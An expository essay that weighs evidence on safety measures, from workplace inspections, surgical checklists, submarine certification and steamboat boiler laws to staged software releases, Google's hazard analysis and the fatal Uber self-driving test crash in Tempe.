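Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues (2022), in *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, reviewed 100 studies of 120 workplace safety measures. Their searches ended in July 2015, and they rated only about a third of the studies as high quality. They report most effects as odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means that a measure made no difference, and when injuries are uncommon, a ratio of 0.6 means about 40 percent fewer of them. When they pooled similar studies that had control groups, they obtained these results:

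| Measure | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering changes, within a year | 0.28 | 0.10–0.75 |
| Engineering changes that work without anyone choosing to use them | 0.31 | 0.24–0.42 |
| Combined measures for workers and their organisation, within a year | 0.62 | 0.40–0.96 |
| Teaching, within a year | 0.90 | 0.56–1.46 |
| Government enforcement, after one to three years | 0.95 | 0.93–0.97 |
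| Physical training, within a year | 1.04 | 0.75–1.44 |

The ranking resembles the order of preference in the Minuteman contracts, with design first and people's conduct last. But the top figure is less reliable than it looks. It comes from two studies, one of a safer knife for opening boxes and one of a safer container for used needles and blades in hospitals. For the container, the calculation includes only injuries that involved containers, the odds of which fell by 82 percent. The odds of an injury from any needle or blade fell by 15 percent, and using that result would change the pooled ratio from 0.28 to about 0.84. Studies of training often count every kind of injury, so a device that nearly eliminates one kind can appear more effective than a course that slightly reduces them all.

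When logging companies in West Virginia began felling trees with machines instead of chainsaws, their odds of injury fell by 73 percent compared with the rest of the state's industry. A programme of training and site visits for loggers in the same state had no measurable effect. Companies that could afford the machines may have differed in other ways, but a gap this large is harder to attribute to those differences alone.

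Hospitals that switched to safer needles also had fewer injuries, but the drop was smaller when busy staff could still choose the familiar old ones. In two studies where hospitals removed the old devices, injuries fell by 51 and 80 percent. At a Texas hospital that left them available, injuries fell by 22 percent.

The test closest to dedicated safety engineering took place in a paper mill. Analysts studied the hazards of a production line, engineers used the findings to redesign it, and the odds of an accident fell by 56 percent compared with another department. However, the line started with about six times as many accidents as that department, so regression to the mean probably explains some of the improvement. In a hospital where cleaners helped assess the risks of their own work, the odds of injury fell by 65 percent, but Dyreborg and colleagues rate that study as low quality.

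Attempts to change behaviour sometimes reduce accidents. A Swedish telephone company tried four methods on its drivers. The odds of an accident fell by 47 percent after group discussions, 40 percent after driver training and 28 percent under a bonus scheme, while an information campaign had no detectable benefit. The company had agreed to act on suggestions from the discussions, so the discussions may have changed more than the drivers' attitudes. The bonus shrank with each accident, which gave drivers a reason not to report accidents.

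Discipline reduced eye injuries at a Norwegian metalworking site that made eye protection compulsory and dismissed workers after two warnings. The injury rate fell at once by 93 percent, from 6.09 to 0.42 per million hours worked, and stayed low for ten years. There was no control group, but gradual improvement elsewhere could hardly explain such a sudden drop. The threat of dismissal suited this problem well because workers choose whether to wear goggles and supervisors can easily see whether they do.

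The effect of a law depends on what it makes employers do. The odds of needle injuries fell 32 percent after an American law required safer needles, but a rule requiring training in surface mines had no convincing effect.

### Inspections by lottery

Government inspectors usually visit workplaces with high injury rates, so regression to the mean can make their visits look effective. Choosing the workplaces at random avoids this problem.

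Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 Californian workplaces that the state had picked at random for safety inspections with 409 similar ones. Injuries fell by 9.4 percent and their cost by 26 percent. The researchers did not have the list the state had chosen from, so they had to find their own comparison group. For this reason, reviewers for the US Department of Labor rate the causal evidence as only moderate in CLEAR's review of the paper.

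The same researchers then studied a federal programme for which they did have the full list. Between 2001 and 2010, 13,251 workplaces with high injury rates entered lotteries for inspection. According to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, the selected workplaces had 3 percent fewer serious injuries over the next four years. If inspections did nothing, chance would produce a difference at least that large 7 percent of the time, so the result narrowly missed the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance.

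The published paper on this programme, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimates a larger effect, with each inspection preventing 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9 percent reduction. The estimates differ partly because the lottery did not fully determine which workplaces were inspected. Inspectors visited about 80 percent of the selected workplaces and 24 percent of the others. Dividing the 3 percent effect by this 56-point difference gives roughly 5 percent per inspection. The longer period and other choices in the analysis presumably account for the rest. The 3 percent figure is the better test of whether inspections work at all, because the researchers had committed to that analysis in advance.

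Other studies also suggest a small effect. *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (Li and Singleton, 2019) compares workplaces just above and just below the injury rate cutoff that the federal programme used to select workplaces for inspection. Inspections reduced cases that led to absence, restricted work or a job transfer, but only in the following calendar year, and other injury rates did not change. A randomised trial in Ontario found an odds ratio of 0.99, with an interval from 0.90 to 1.09, which is compatible with both no effect and the 5 percent reduction implied by the federal lottery.

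Dyreborg and colleagues give two figures for the long-term reduction from enforcement, 23 percent in the text and 4 percent in a table. The smaller figure is more credible because none of the controlled enforcement studies they describe found a reduction of more than 14 percent.

Even a small effect can justify the expense. A federal inspection cost the government about $3,400 and, on the cautious estimate, prevented 0.8 serious injuries. That is about $4,250 per injury prevented, not counting what employers spent to comply. Johnson and colleagues calculate that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces where inspections were likely to prevent the most.

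### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the operating team goes through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. For example, the team confirms who the patient is and later counts the instruments and sponges.

Alex Haynes and colleagues introduced a surgical safety checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries for the first international study of it, *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (2009). Deaths fell from 1.5 percent of 3,733 patients before the checklist to 0.8 percent of 3,955 after it, and complications fell from 11 to 7 percent.

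In 2010, Ontario began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared more than 100,000 operations before hospitals adopted a checklist with more than 100,000 afterwards. The death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 percent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 percent, but chance could explain both changes. The results make it very unlikely that the checklist halved deaths, but they don't rule out a smaller benefit. If the fall in deaths was real, it meant about 64 fewer deaths in three months.

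One explanation for the difference is that staff in Ontario filled in the checklist without carrying out the steps on it. The reports that it was used in nearly every operation came from the hospitals themselves. The surgeon Lucian Leape favoured this explanation in a commentary published with the study. It fits the evidence on needles, since a checklist works only if a team decides to use it properly.

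The first study may also have overestimated the benefit. It had no control hospitals, and staff knew researchers were watching. In its four hospitals in high-income countries, which resemble Ontario's most closely, the death rate fell only from 0.9 to 0.6 percent, a drop that could have been due to chance.

A later Norwegian trial helps decide between these explanations. Arvid Haugen and colleagues (2015) had surgical departments at two hospitals start using the checklist in random order. The complication rate fell from 19.9 to 11.5 percent, while the change in deaths was too small to distinguish from chance. So the checklist probably prevents complications when departments introduce it carefully, but a reporting requirement does not ensure that they will. Observers could have tested this in Ontario by sitting in on a random sample of operations and comparing what the teams did with what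 the hospitals reported.

### The US Navy's submarines

The US Navy has a far more demanding system called SUBSAFE for checking its submarines. It began in June 1963, two months after the *Thresher* sank on a deep test dive with 129 people aboard.

Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told Congress what the Navy thinks happened to the submarine *Thresher*. It had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last overhaul, a shipyard tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic technique, on the condition that this did not delay the ship. Fourteen percent of those tested were substandard, which suggests there were more than 400 bad joints on board. One or more probably failed, letting in seawater that short-circuited electrical equipment. The reactor then shut down, and ice blocked the pipes used to blow water out of the ballast tanks.

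This account is still disputed. *U.S. Navy Non-Combat Submarine Losses and Major Accidents* (Cox, 2018) reports that acoustic experts argue any leak at that depth would have been very loud, yet recordings of the sinking contain no such sound. The Navy could act without settling the question because investigators had found poor specifications, workmanship, maintenance and operating procedures, all of which needed correcting.

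SUBSAFE certifies only that a submarine will keep water out and can return to the surface if some gets in. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. Within that scope, SUBSAFE covers design, materials, construction and testing. The Navy will not certify any piece of work without a signed record, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done". NAVSEA, the command responsible for building and maintaining the Navy's ships, can trace some materials back to the quarry. Anyone who later opens a certified system must document the repair and restore the certification. Crews and shipyards also inspect critical parts at fixed intervals. Auditors check the records of individual submarines and the procedures of each organisation that works on them, including NAVSEA's own headquarters.

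The Navy divides authority among three independent offices:

- The programme manager is responsible for cost, schedule and compliance.
- The technical authority sets the requirements and decides whether to allow an exception.
- The safety and quality office runs SUBSAFE and audits the work.

The executive in charge of submarine programmes gives final approval for a new submarine's sea trials, but must first resolve any dissent and confirm that all three offices agree. A second review follows before the submarine begins unrestricted operations. In slides for a safety workshop, Rear Admiral Duryea justifies these checks partly by arguing that an honest mistake can be as deadly as malpractice.

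The Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, and the U.S. Naval Institute puts the deaths at 454. Since then it has lost one, the *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard and was not SUBSAFE-certified. At the earlier rate of one loss every three years, the Navy would have lost about 21 more in the 63 years to 2026, and the chance of losing one or none would have been about 1 in 60 million.

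But submarines had already become much safer before 1963. Cox's list contains only three commissioned submarines lost at sea between the end of the Second World War and the start of SUBSAFE: the *Cochino* in 1949, the *Stickleback* about a decade later, and the *Thresher*. The prediction depends heavily on which of the earlier losses one counts:

| Losses counted before SUBSAFE | Losses predicted for the next 63 years |
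|---|---|
| All 16 since 1915 | 21 |
| The three after 1945 | 11 |
| The *Cochino* and *Stickleback* only | 7 |
| The *Thresher* only | 4 |

The sinking of the *Thresher* prompted the programme, so counting it inflates the earlier loss rate, which is a good reason to leave it out. With so few losses, the earlier rate is also very uncertain. If the annual risk had never changed after 1945, there would still be about a 3 percent chance of at least three of the four postwar losses falling before SUBSAFE. Without the *Thresher*, the chance of at least two of the remaining three falling before it would be about 12 percent.

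Counting only the *Thresher* also makes sense, because SUBSAFE does not deal with fires or collisions. The *Cochino* sank after an electrical fire and battery explosions, and the *Stickleback* sank after she lost power, surfaced in front of a destroyer escort and was rammed. The *Thresher* is therefore probably the only postwar loss of the kind SUBSAFE exists to prevent. One such loss in nearly 18 years, followed by none in 63, is consistent with the programme working, but it is far too little evidence to prove that it does.

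Other changes also reduced the expected number of losses. The fleet has roughly halved since the late 1980s, to about 70 submarines. If it was half as large for half of the 63 years, the prediction of 11 losses falls to about eight. Nuclear propulsion also removed some of the old dangers. Four of the losses between 1915 and 1927 were collisions, and a nuclear submarine spends much less time on the surface. Two others, the *S-5* and the *Squalus*, flooded through air intakes for their engines. Britain, with a smaller fleet, has not lost a submarine at sea since 1951, 12 years before SUBSAFE existed. But the Soviet and Russian navies lost at least four nuclear submarines at sea between 1970 and 2000, so nuclear propulsion does not make submarines safe by itself. Most of those losses began with fires and explosions, so they provide little evidence about whether SUBSAFE prevents flooding.

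Sullivan says the evidence indicates that SUBSAFE would not have prevented the loss of the *Scorpion*, but according to Cox, neither the court of inquiry nor the later structural analysis could determine why she sank. The Navy's treatment of her loss therefore calls for some caution, and a count of submarine losses should include her.

Individual cases provide some support for SUBSAFE. In January 2005 the *San Francisco* hit an undersea mountain at high speed. One sailor died, but the pressure hull held, and the crew surfaced the submarine and returned to Guam. SUBSAFE certifies this ability to keep the hull intact and surface, though nobody knows whether an uncertified submarine of the same design would have sunk.

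The programme's own audits show why its clean record is an unreliable guide. In the mid-1980s, reviewers found complacency and a tendency to treat standards as goals instead of requirements, even though no certified submarine had been lost in two decades. The independent safety office dates only from September 1985, so the present division of authority cannot explain the good record before then. The share of joints and valves that fail inspection each year would be a better measure. The Navy has the records to calculate it, and part failures, unlike submarine losses, are common enough to show a trend.

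### Airliners

Commercial flying has become much safer, though its overall record can't isolate the effect of any one safeguard. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?*, calculated that the chance of a passenger dying in an accident or attack after boarding a commercial flight fell from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. The risk fell 39-fold, halving about every nine years. Downer would credit much of this improvement to learning from crashes.

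Barnett and Reig Torra also found that the risk in the most dangerous group of countries was about 36 times that in the safest. Airlines everywhere fly many of the same certified Boeing and Airbus models, so differences in design standards are unlikely to explain most of this gap. Training, maintenance, airports and government oversight probably matter more. The exact ratio is uncertain because the estimate for the safest countries is based on very few deaths.

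A single year's figures can make flying look safer or more dangerous than it is. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, counted 72 deaths on scheduled commercial flights in 2023 and 296 in 2024. One crash, of a Jeju Air Boeing 737 in South Korea, accounted for 179 of the 2024 deaths. The accident rate rose from 1.87 to 2.56 per million departures, but it includes serious injuries from turbulence as well as crashes. The 2024 rate was still below the 2.94 of 2019. In June 2025 an Air India Boeing 787 crashed at Ahmedabad and killed 241 people on board, more than three times the worldwide total for 2023.

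Terrain warnings are easier to evaluate because they are meant to prevent only one kind of accident, in which the crew flies a working aircraft into the ground. The US Federal Aviation Administration required the first version on large airliners after the TWA crash near Dulles in 1974. That version measured the height above the ground directly below, so it could not warn of a mountain ahead until the ground began to rise. In December 1995, an American Airlines 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia, little more than ten seconds after the warning, and 159 people died. Newer systems compare the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain, which can give the crew much more time. The United States required them on existing airliners by 2005.

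Loss of control has since replaced flight into terrain as the leading cause of death in Boeing's accident statistics. Better training or maintenance should have reduced both kinds of accident, so the change in their order is evidence that the warnings themselves had an effect. Satellite navigation, which spread at about the same time and also helps crews avoid mountains, may explain part of the change.

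Individual flights provide more direct evidence. In May 2015, an Air France Boeing 777 flying from Malabo to Douala went around storms and headed toward Mount Cameroon at 9,000 feet. The mountain is more than 13,000 feet high. After the system issued a pull-up warning, the crew climbed to safety. Investigators could see from the flight path and a map that the aircraft had been about to hit the mountain, so they did not need a change in the accident rate to infer that the warning had prevented an accident.

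Even so, terrain warnings can explain only a small part of aviation's improvement. Crashes into terrain once caused about half of all deaths, so preventing every one of them would have halved the risk, far short of the 39-fold improvement. The warnings also work only if the crew believes them. In May 2012 the pilots of a Sukhoi Superjet on a demonstration flight in Indonesia assumed the system's map was wrong and switched the warning off. The aircraft hit Mount Salak, killing all 45 people on board. Investigators found in a simulator that the pilots could have cleared the mountain by responding up to 24 seconds after the first warning.

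## When technology changes faster than it can be analysed

Engineers took about 30 years to make terrain warnings work well on airliners. They had that much time because terrain barely changes and airliners change slowly. Each of the three approaches to safety works less well when developers alter a system every few weeks.

Suppose a team needs three months to analyse a system's hazards, and the developers release a new version every month. By the time the team reports, its analysis describes a version three releases old. Many of the findings will still apply, but someone has to check which ones. Standards lag further behind, because committees usually write down practices that several companies have already tried. Investigators may need a year to explain an accident, and by then nobody may be using the version that caused it. Punishing operators also makes less sense when the risk came from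 last week's update and they didn't know about it.

An accident-free record also loses its value with each new version, because testers have to start counting hours again or argue that the change was too small to matter.

### Three kinds of speed

People who complain that a technology moves too fast may be referring to different kinds of speed. How fast the design changes determines how long an analysis stays accurate. How fast a new version is deployed determines how many people depend on it before anyone has much experience with it. How fast a failure spreads determines how long people have to intervene.

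A system's design can change at a very different speed from the one at which its failures unfold. The design of a nuclear reactor may hardly change in 20 years, yet its operators may have only minutes to respond to a stuck valve. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers worldwide at once. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but about 8.5 million Windows computers had already crashed, and many could not start up to receive the correction. CrowdStrike could have greatly reduced the damage, without slowing its design work, by sending the update to 1 percent of its customers first.

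### Exploding boilers

In an essay from the early 1990s, reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021), Leveson compares software with the high-pressure steam engine, which spread before engineers understood its dangers. James Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton built low-pressure engines, and Watt opposed higher pressures because he expected explosions. After their patent expired in 1800, Oliver Evans in the United States and Richard Trevithick in England built high-pressure engines, which were more powerful and cheaper to run.

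Steam engines improved much faster than their boilers. Engineers knew little about how pressure built up in a boiler or how corrosion weakened it. They fitted safety valves, along with lead plugs meant to melt if the boiler overheated, but explosions became more frequent. Designers misunderstood the causes, and they also assumed that owners and operators would be careful and competent. But operators had little training, and overriding a safety device could get more work out of the engine.

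Critics mostly blamed operators and owners for boiler explosions on American steamboats and rarely mentioned the designers. The engineers who ran the engines sometimes had only three months' apprenticeship, and people often accused them of drunkenness and negligence. But the boats' design was also dangerous, because the main engine drove the pump that supplied water to the boilers. When the boat stopped, so did the pump, while the fires kept burning. The water level could then fall far enough to expose and weaken the hot metal. Most explosions happened at or near docks. A separately powered pump, which became common around 1850, let the crew add water while the boat stood still.

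In 1830 a boiler explosion on the *Helen McGregor* near Memphis killed about 60 people. The US Treasury then paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to investigate why boilers exploded, in what historians consider the first federal grant for scientific research. The researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry. They disproved a popular theory that water in a boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, which then exploded. They also found that injecting water into very hot steam lowered the pressure, although many people believed it caused explosions. The institute printed only 500 separate copies of the report. In 1849, more than a decade after the experiments ended, the Commissioner of Patents published long extracts in an edition of 10,000.

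### What the steamboat laws achieved

Alabama began requiring inspections in 1826 and other states followed, but Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* calls these laws virtually ineffective because they covered only travel within each state. In 1838, after the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people, Congress required two boiler inspections a year. The law did not state what inspectors should look for, and boat owners paid the inspectors. It relied more on blame, treating an explosion as evidence of negligence in civil cases and allowing manslaughter charges when people died. In *United States v. Farnham* (1853), a federal court held that prosecutors charging a captain under this law did not need to prove negligence or wilful misconduct. Few victims sued, partly because many owners could not have paid damages.

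The second law, in 1852, required government inspectors to test each boiler every year by filling it with water and raising the pressure to one and a half times its working level. Water stores little energy under pressure, so a weak boiler would normally leak instead of exploding. The law also capped the working pressure, required an adequate water supply and a safety valve locked against tampering, and let inspectors license engineers and pilots.

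Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, a draft paper, combined explosion records from the western rivers with estimates of how far people travelled. Adding up their yearly figures gives these rates, where a person-mile is one person travelling one mile:

| Period | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles | Deaths per year |
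|---|---|---|---|
| 1831–38, before the first law took effect | 21 | 246 | 92 |
| 1839–52, between the laws | 9 | 92 | 111 |
| 1853–60, after the second law | 2.3 | 28 | 72 |

Between the first two periods, the risk of dying per mile of steamboat travel fell by more than 60 percent, but yearly deaths rose because travel grew more than enough to offset the lower risk.

To estimate the effect of the 1852 law, Langlois and colleagues projected the earlier trend forward. This gave about 131 explosions from 1853 to 1860, compared with 47 in their records. The gap was widest at first, with about 22 projected and five recorded in 1853, and had narrowed to ten and six by 1860. The law may therefore have brought forward improvements that would have come anyway. Better pumps, gauges and boiler materials were spreading at about the same time, which could account for some of the difference. But when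 the researchers repeated the analysis as if the law dated from 1848 or 1850, they found no significant effect, so something probably changed around 1852.

They found no effect from the 1838 law and describe safety as improving steadily from the start. But in their yearly figures, the explosion rate hardly changed from 1833 to 1838, then fell by more than half in 1839. The law may have had more effect than the regression suggests, or the design may have stopped changing so quickly. The historian Louis Hunter, whom they quote, wrote that the western steamboat engine had reached its fully developed form by the end of the 1830s. From then on, craftsmen could make small improvements to a familiar machine.

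The 1852 law did not cover locomotives or factories. In 1905 boiler explosions killed 383 people in the United States but only 14 in Britain, which had about half the population and already had high standards in force. American engineers did not adopt uniform boiler codes until more than a century after Watt's patent expired.

Leveson prefers standards that set general criteria and require competent people to choose the method. She warns that standards requiring a particular technique often fall behind the technology. *The Practical Engineers’ Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes the US Treasury's trouble with one required device, the Evans safety guard, which steamboat engineers rebelled against after 1852. Leveson also doesn't conclude that governments should always regulate early. Britain's rules for high-voltage electricity required more insulation than necessary, and critics blamed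 them for slowing its spread, although British engineers believed they also prevented fires and injuries.

### Whether some accidents are inevitable

Boiler codes worked well partly because boilers are fairly simple. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however carefully people run them. Such systems are complex, meaning that their parts can affect one another through connections that designers did not intend and operators cannot see. They are also tightly coupled, so trouble in one part quickly reaches others and leaves little time to intervene. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a cancelled lecture does not close the library. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled.

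Perrow thought complex, tightly coupled systems place contradictory demands on managers. People on the spot need freedom to improvise because the systems are complex, but they also need to obey a central plan immediately because the systems are tightly coupled. Rapid change makes the complexity worse. Ten components have 45 possible pairs and 20 have 190, so a team that doubles the number of components has about four times as many possible interactions to check.

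Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others at Berkeley responded to Perrow by studying what they called high-reliability organisations, which did dangerous work with few accidents. They found that crews on American aircraft carriers could switch between the two styles of management. Officers normally gave the orders, but during landings even the most junior sailor on deck could stop operations if they saw a danger. Crews also trained constantly, and several people watched each landing. This answers Perrow's point about contradictory demands, but the researchers chose organisations for their good records, which weakens their evidence in the same way as the *Columbia* board's.

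Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested both theories on the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). No accident had ever caused a nuclear explosion, which seems to support the optimists, so Sagan looked for near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. The alarm also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, somebody had wired it incorrectly, so it signalled nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway, flashing his lights, to stop them.

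Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the record better. A defender of high-reliability organisations could answer that the officer did stop the aircraft. The two theories are hard to test against each other because Perrow gives no date by which an accident must happen, and his opponents can stop calling an organisation highly reliable once it has one. Sagan's evidence is more persuasive on the narrower point that a safeguard can create the danger it is meant to prevent. The alarm in Duluth existed to protect the bases. In 1966, metal plates added to the Fermi reactor near Detroit as a safety measure came loose and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Engineers therefore need to analyse how a new safeguard could affect the rest of the system, as well as the failure it is meant to prevent.

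### Releasing software in stages

Large web services are complex and often tightly coupled, and their engineers may change them many times a day. They also fail often enough for the failures to be counted, which makes them one of the few fast-moving technologies with usable data.

Many companies limit the damage from faulty updates through staged release. They give a new version to perhaps 1 percent of users, compare its errors with the old version's, and extend it to more users only if it performs well. If errors rise, software can automatically restore the old version, which engineers call a rollback.

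Companies also use an *error budget*, the amount of failure they will accept in a given period. A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so a service that promises 99.9 percent availability can fail for about 43 of them. Developers can keep releasing new features until they use up the budget, then they stop and work on reliability. A bad release that makes the service fail completely for half an hour uses 30 of the 43 minutes if every user has the new version, but the equivalent of only 0.3 minutes if 1 percent of users have it.

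Staged release works best for faults that appear quickly. If the new version handles 10,000 requests a minute, a fault that affects one request in 1,000 will appear about ten times a minute. It would take about 50 hours to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a fault that affects one request in 10 million.

A rollback can also fail. *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025), a workshop at which Google engineers taught hazard analysis, gave an example. A new version of a system no longer needs a supporting service, so someone switches the service off to save resources. When a fault then appears in the new version, the old one cannot restart because it still depends on that service.

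Redundancy can also cause an outage. In October 2025, Amazon's DynamoDB database service failed in an important American region. According to Amazon, it ran several copies of the program that updated the service's internet addresses, so that updates would continue if one copy failed. One copy fell behind and overwrote a newer set of addresses with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old set as out of date, which left the service with no addresses. Entropic Thoughts, a blog, reports that an outsider could find the underlying problems by applying STPA to public information. However, its author already knew about the outage, so this does not show that STPA would have predicted it.

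### Google's use of STPA

Google first used STPA, the method that looks for unsafe commands and the reasons for them, in 2020. A 2021 outage, which Google's engineers describe in an article published by USENIX, illustrates why they wanted more than error budgets. Google had a program that reduced a service's share of computing resources if the service was using less than its allowance. The program received a usage figure for one critical service that was far too low, and it scheduled a large cut. The cut was delayed for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but nobody received a notice, and the cut caused a major outage. The service had been running normally during those weeks, so its error budget gave no warning.

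The Google engineers report that designers often understand the information a program receives less well than the commands it gives. In Google Maps, for instance, one design compared each new list of road closures with the previous list and sent only the differences to the map. If the command to add a closure got lost, the next comparison would find no difference, and the map would show the road as open indefinitely. No component had to fail for this to happen. Klein and colleagues say the engineers found and corrected the flaw before it caused an incident. They estimate that dealing with it takes 26 engineer-hours during design, compared with months in a running system.

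The method also suits fast-changing software better than one might expect. Holthaus reports in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that a typical diagram of who controls what in a Google system has 10 to 15 boxes. Programmers may rewrite thousands of lines of code without changing such a diagram, so parts of the analysis can remain valid through many versions. But a small change to the source of a usage figure could create a new hazard without changing the diagram.

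Evidence that STPA reduces Google's outages is limited. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes a 2021 pilot in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects behind at least four major incidents. The incidents had already happened, so the pilot has the same hindsight problem as the DynamoDB exercise. Google's engineers have since reported finding hundreds of scenarios with a few engineer-weeks per analysis, and Klein, Barroso and Holthaus (2026), in *STPA for Software Workshop*, mention dozens of critical systems. They have not published outage rates from before and after the analyses. Google could measure the effect by randomly choosing which services to analyse first and comparing their outages over the next year with those of the services still waiting.

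Persuading engineers to use STPA has been difficult. Holthaus reports that a three-day workshop filled within days, but only about half of those who registered came, and most of them did not go on to analyse their own systems. Google is now adapting the method to make it more practical for commercial software, according to its *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*.

### Whether faster release means more failures

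A team that releases software more often can have a lower failure rate and still have more failures. Suppose it goes from ten releases a month, one of which fails, to 100 releases, two of which fail. The failure rate has dropped from 10 percent to 2 percent, but the number of failures has doubled. If the team also cuts the time to repair each failure from four hours to ten minutes, users lose 20 minutes of service a month instead of 240.

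DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, has surveyed software teams for more than ten years. For much of that time, it found that teams that released more often also had fewer failed changes. Good automated tests could explain both, so the surveys do not show that a careless team would become safer by releasing more often.

AI coding tools have increased the amount of new code without always increasing the capacity to check it. In DORA's 2024 survey, each 25 percent increase in AI adoption was associated with a 7.2 percent decrease in release stability and a 1.5 percent decrease in throughput, the speed at which teams deliver changes, according to TechTarget. AI use was still associated with less stable releases in the 2025 survey (Google Cloud, 2025). Teams gained from AI if they could change their part of the software without waiting for others and learned quickly when something broke.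 Teams with tightly coupled systems gained little or nothing, much as Perrow might have expected.

These surveys don't show whether the problem became better or worse between the two years, because the 2025 report gave its results in standard deviations instead of percentages. Comparisons with surveys from before 2024 are also difficult because DORA changed its measures that year (RedMonk, 2025). It began counting the time needed to recover from a failure as part of throughput, and added unplanned repair releases to its measure of instability. The surveys also rely on what people say about their own teams, and 90 percent of respondents in 2025 used AI at work, which leaves few non-users for comparison.

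DORA's newest report, from June 2026, examines the financial return on AI tools. According to @IT's *「生成AIは失敗だった？」* (2026), a Japanese article about the report, it warns of an early dip in productivity, partly because developers have more code to check and partly because testing and approval become bottlenecks. Data from CircleCI, which sells automated testing, also suggest that checking is under strain. Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, reports that activity on CircleCI's service grew by 59 percent in a year, while the success rate for changes to the main version of customers' software fell to 70.8 percent, the lowest in five years. But these failures occurred during building and testing, usually before users saw the code, and some were faults that the tests correctly caught, so the figure doesn't show that outages rose.

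The evidence is consistent with releases becoming less stable when there are more changes than the checks can handle. It offers weaker support for the idea that frequent releases are dangerous in themselves, since small changes are easier to test and undo.

### Failures that cannot be undone

Web companies can accept some outages and learn from them because most are brief and do little lasting harm. Google's engineers found error budgets less useful for privacy breaches and lost data, which they describe as having "error budgets of zero". If a service with 100 million users releases a new version to 1 percent of them and that version publishes their private messages, a million people are affected. A rollback stops further leaks but can't restore the privacy of messages that people have already read.

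A team with an error budget of zero gets no warning before the first breach, and by then it is too late. Some harms take months to appear, so a release can pass every stage before anyone notices them. AI developers who release models in stages have the same problem with delayed or permanent harms.

Engineers can sometimes make a failure reversible. If a program hides deleted files for 30 days before erasing them, a user can recover files deleted by mistake with some inconvenience. Google's delay before cutting a service's resources had the same purpose, and it would probably have worked if someone had received a message. When no delay or backup can reverse a harm, engineers still have to find the hazard before release, and a faster schedule gives them less time.

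## Accidents with AI systems

Driverless cars provide the best evidence of how often AI systems cause accidents, because American companies must report their cars' crashes and one company also publishes how far its cars drive. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a command line or a browser, have no comparable record. Most evidence about their accidents comes from investigations of single incidents.

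### The death of a pedestrian in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software was driving, and a human operator supervised it from the driver's seat. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was then about 110 metres away, travelling at 45 mph, and could have stopped in about 30 metres on a dry road.

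The software never recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Transport Topics' *NTSB Slams Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture* reports that it switched between classifications, and each time it did, it discarded its record of how she had been moving. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, avoiding one would have taken harder braking than its specification allowed. Uber had designed the software not to brake hard if that would only reduce the severity of an unavoidable crash, and relied on the operator to intervene.

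Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them. It therefore depended on the operator's conduct, which the Minuteman contracts had ranked last, below protective devices and warnings. The operator was on her second loop of a test route, looking down towards her phone. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

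The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also described the operator's long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching an automated system that rarely needs intervention. Uber had recently cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and it did too little to check that the remaining operator was watching the road. Its self-driving unit had no adequate procedure for assessing risks and lacked staff with a background in safety management. A fault tree for "the car does not brake for a pedestrian" would have shown how much depended on one person's attention.

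The board voted 3–0 that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road (Insurance Journal, 2019). It listed Uber's failings as contributing factors, along with Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. This ranking fits poorly with the statement by the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, that the collision was "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber.

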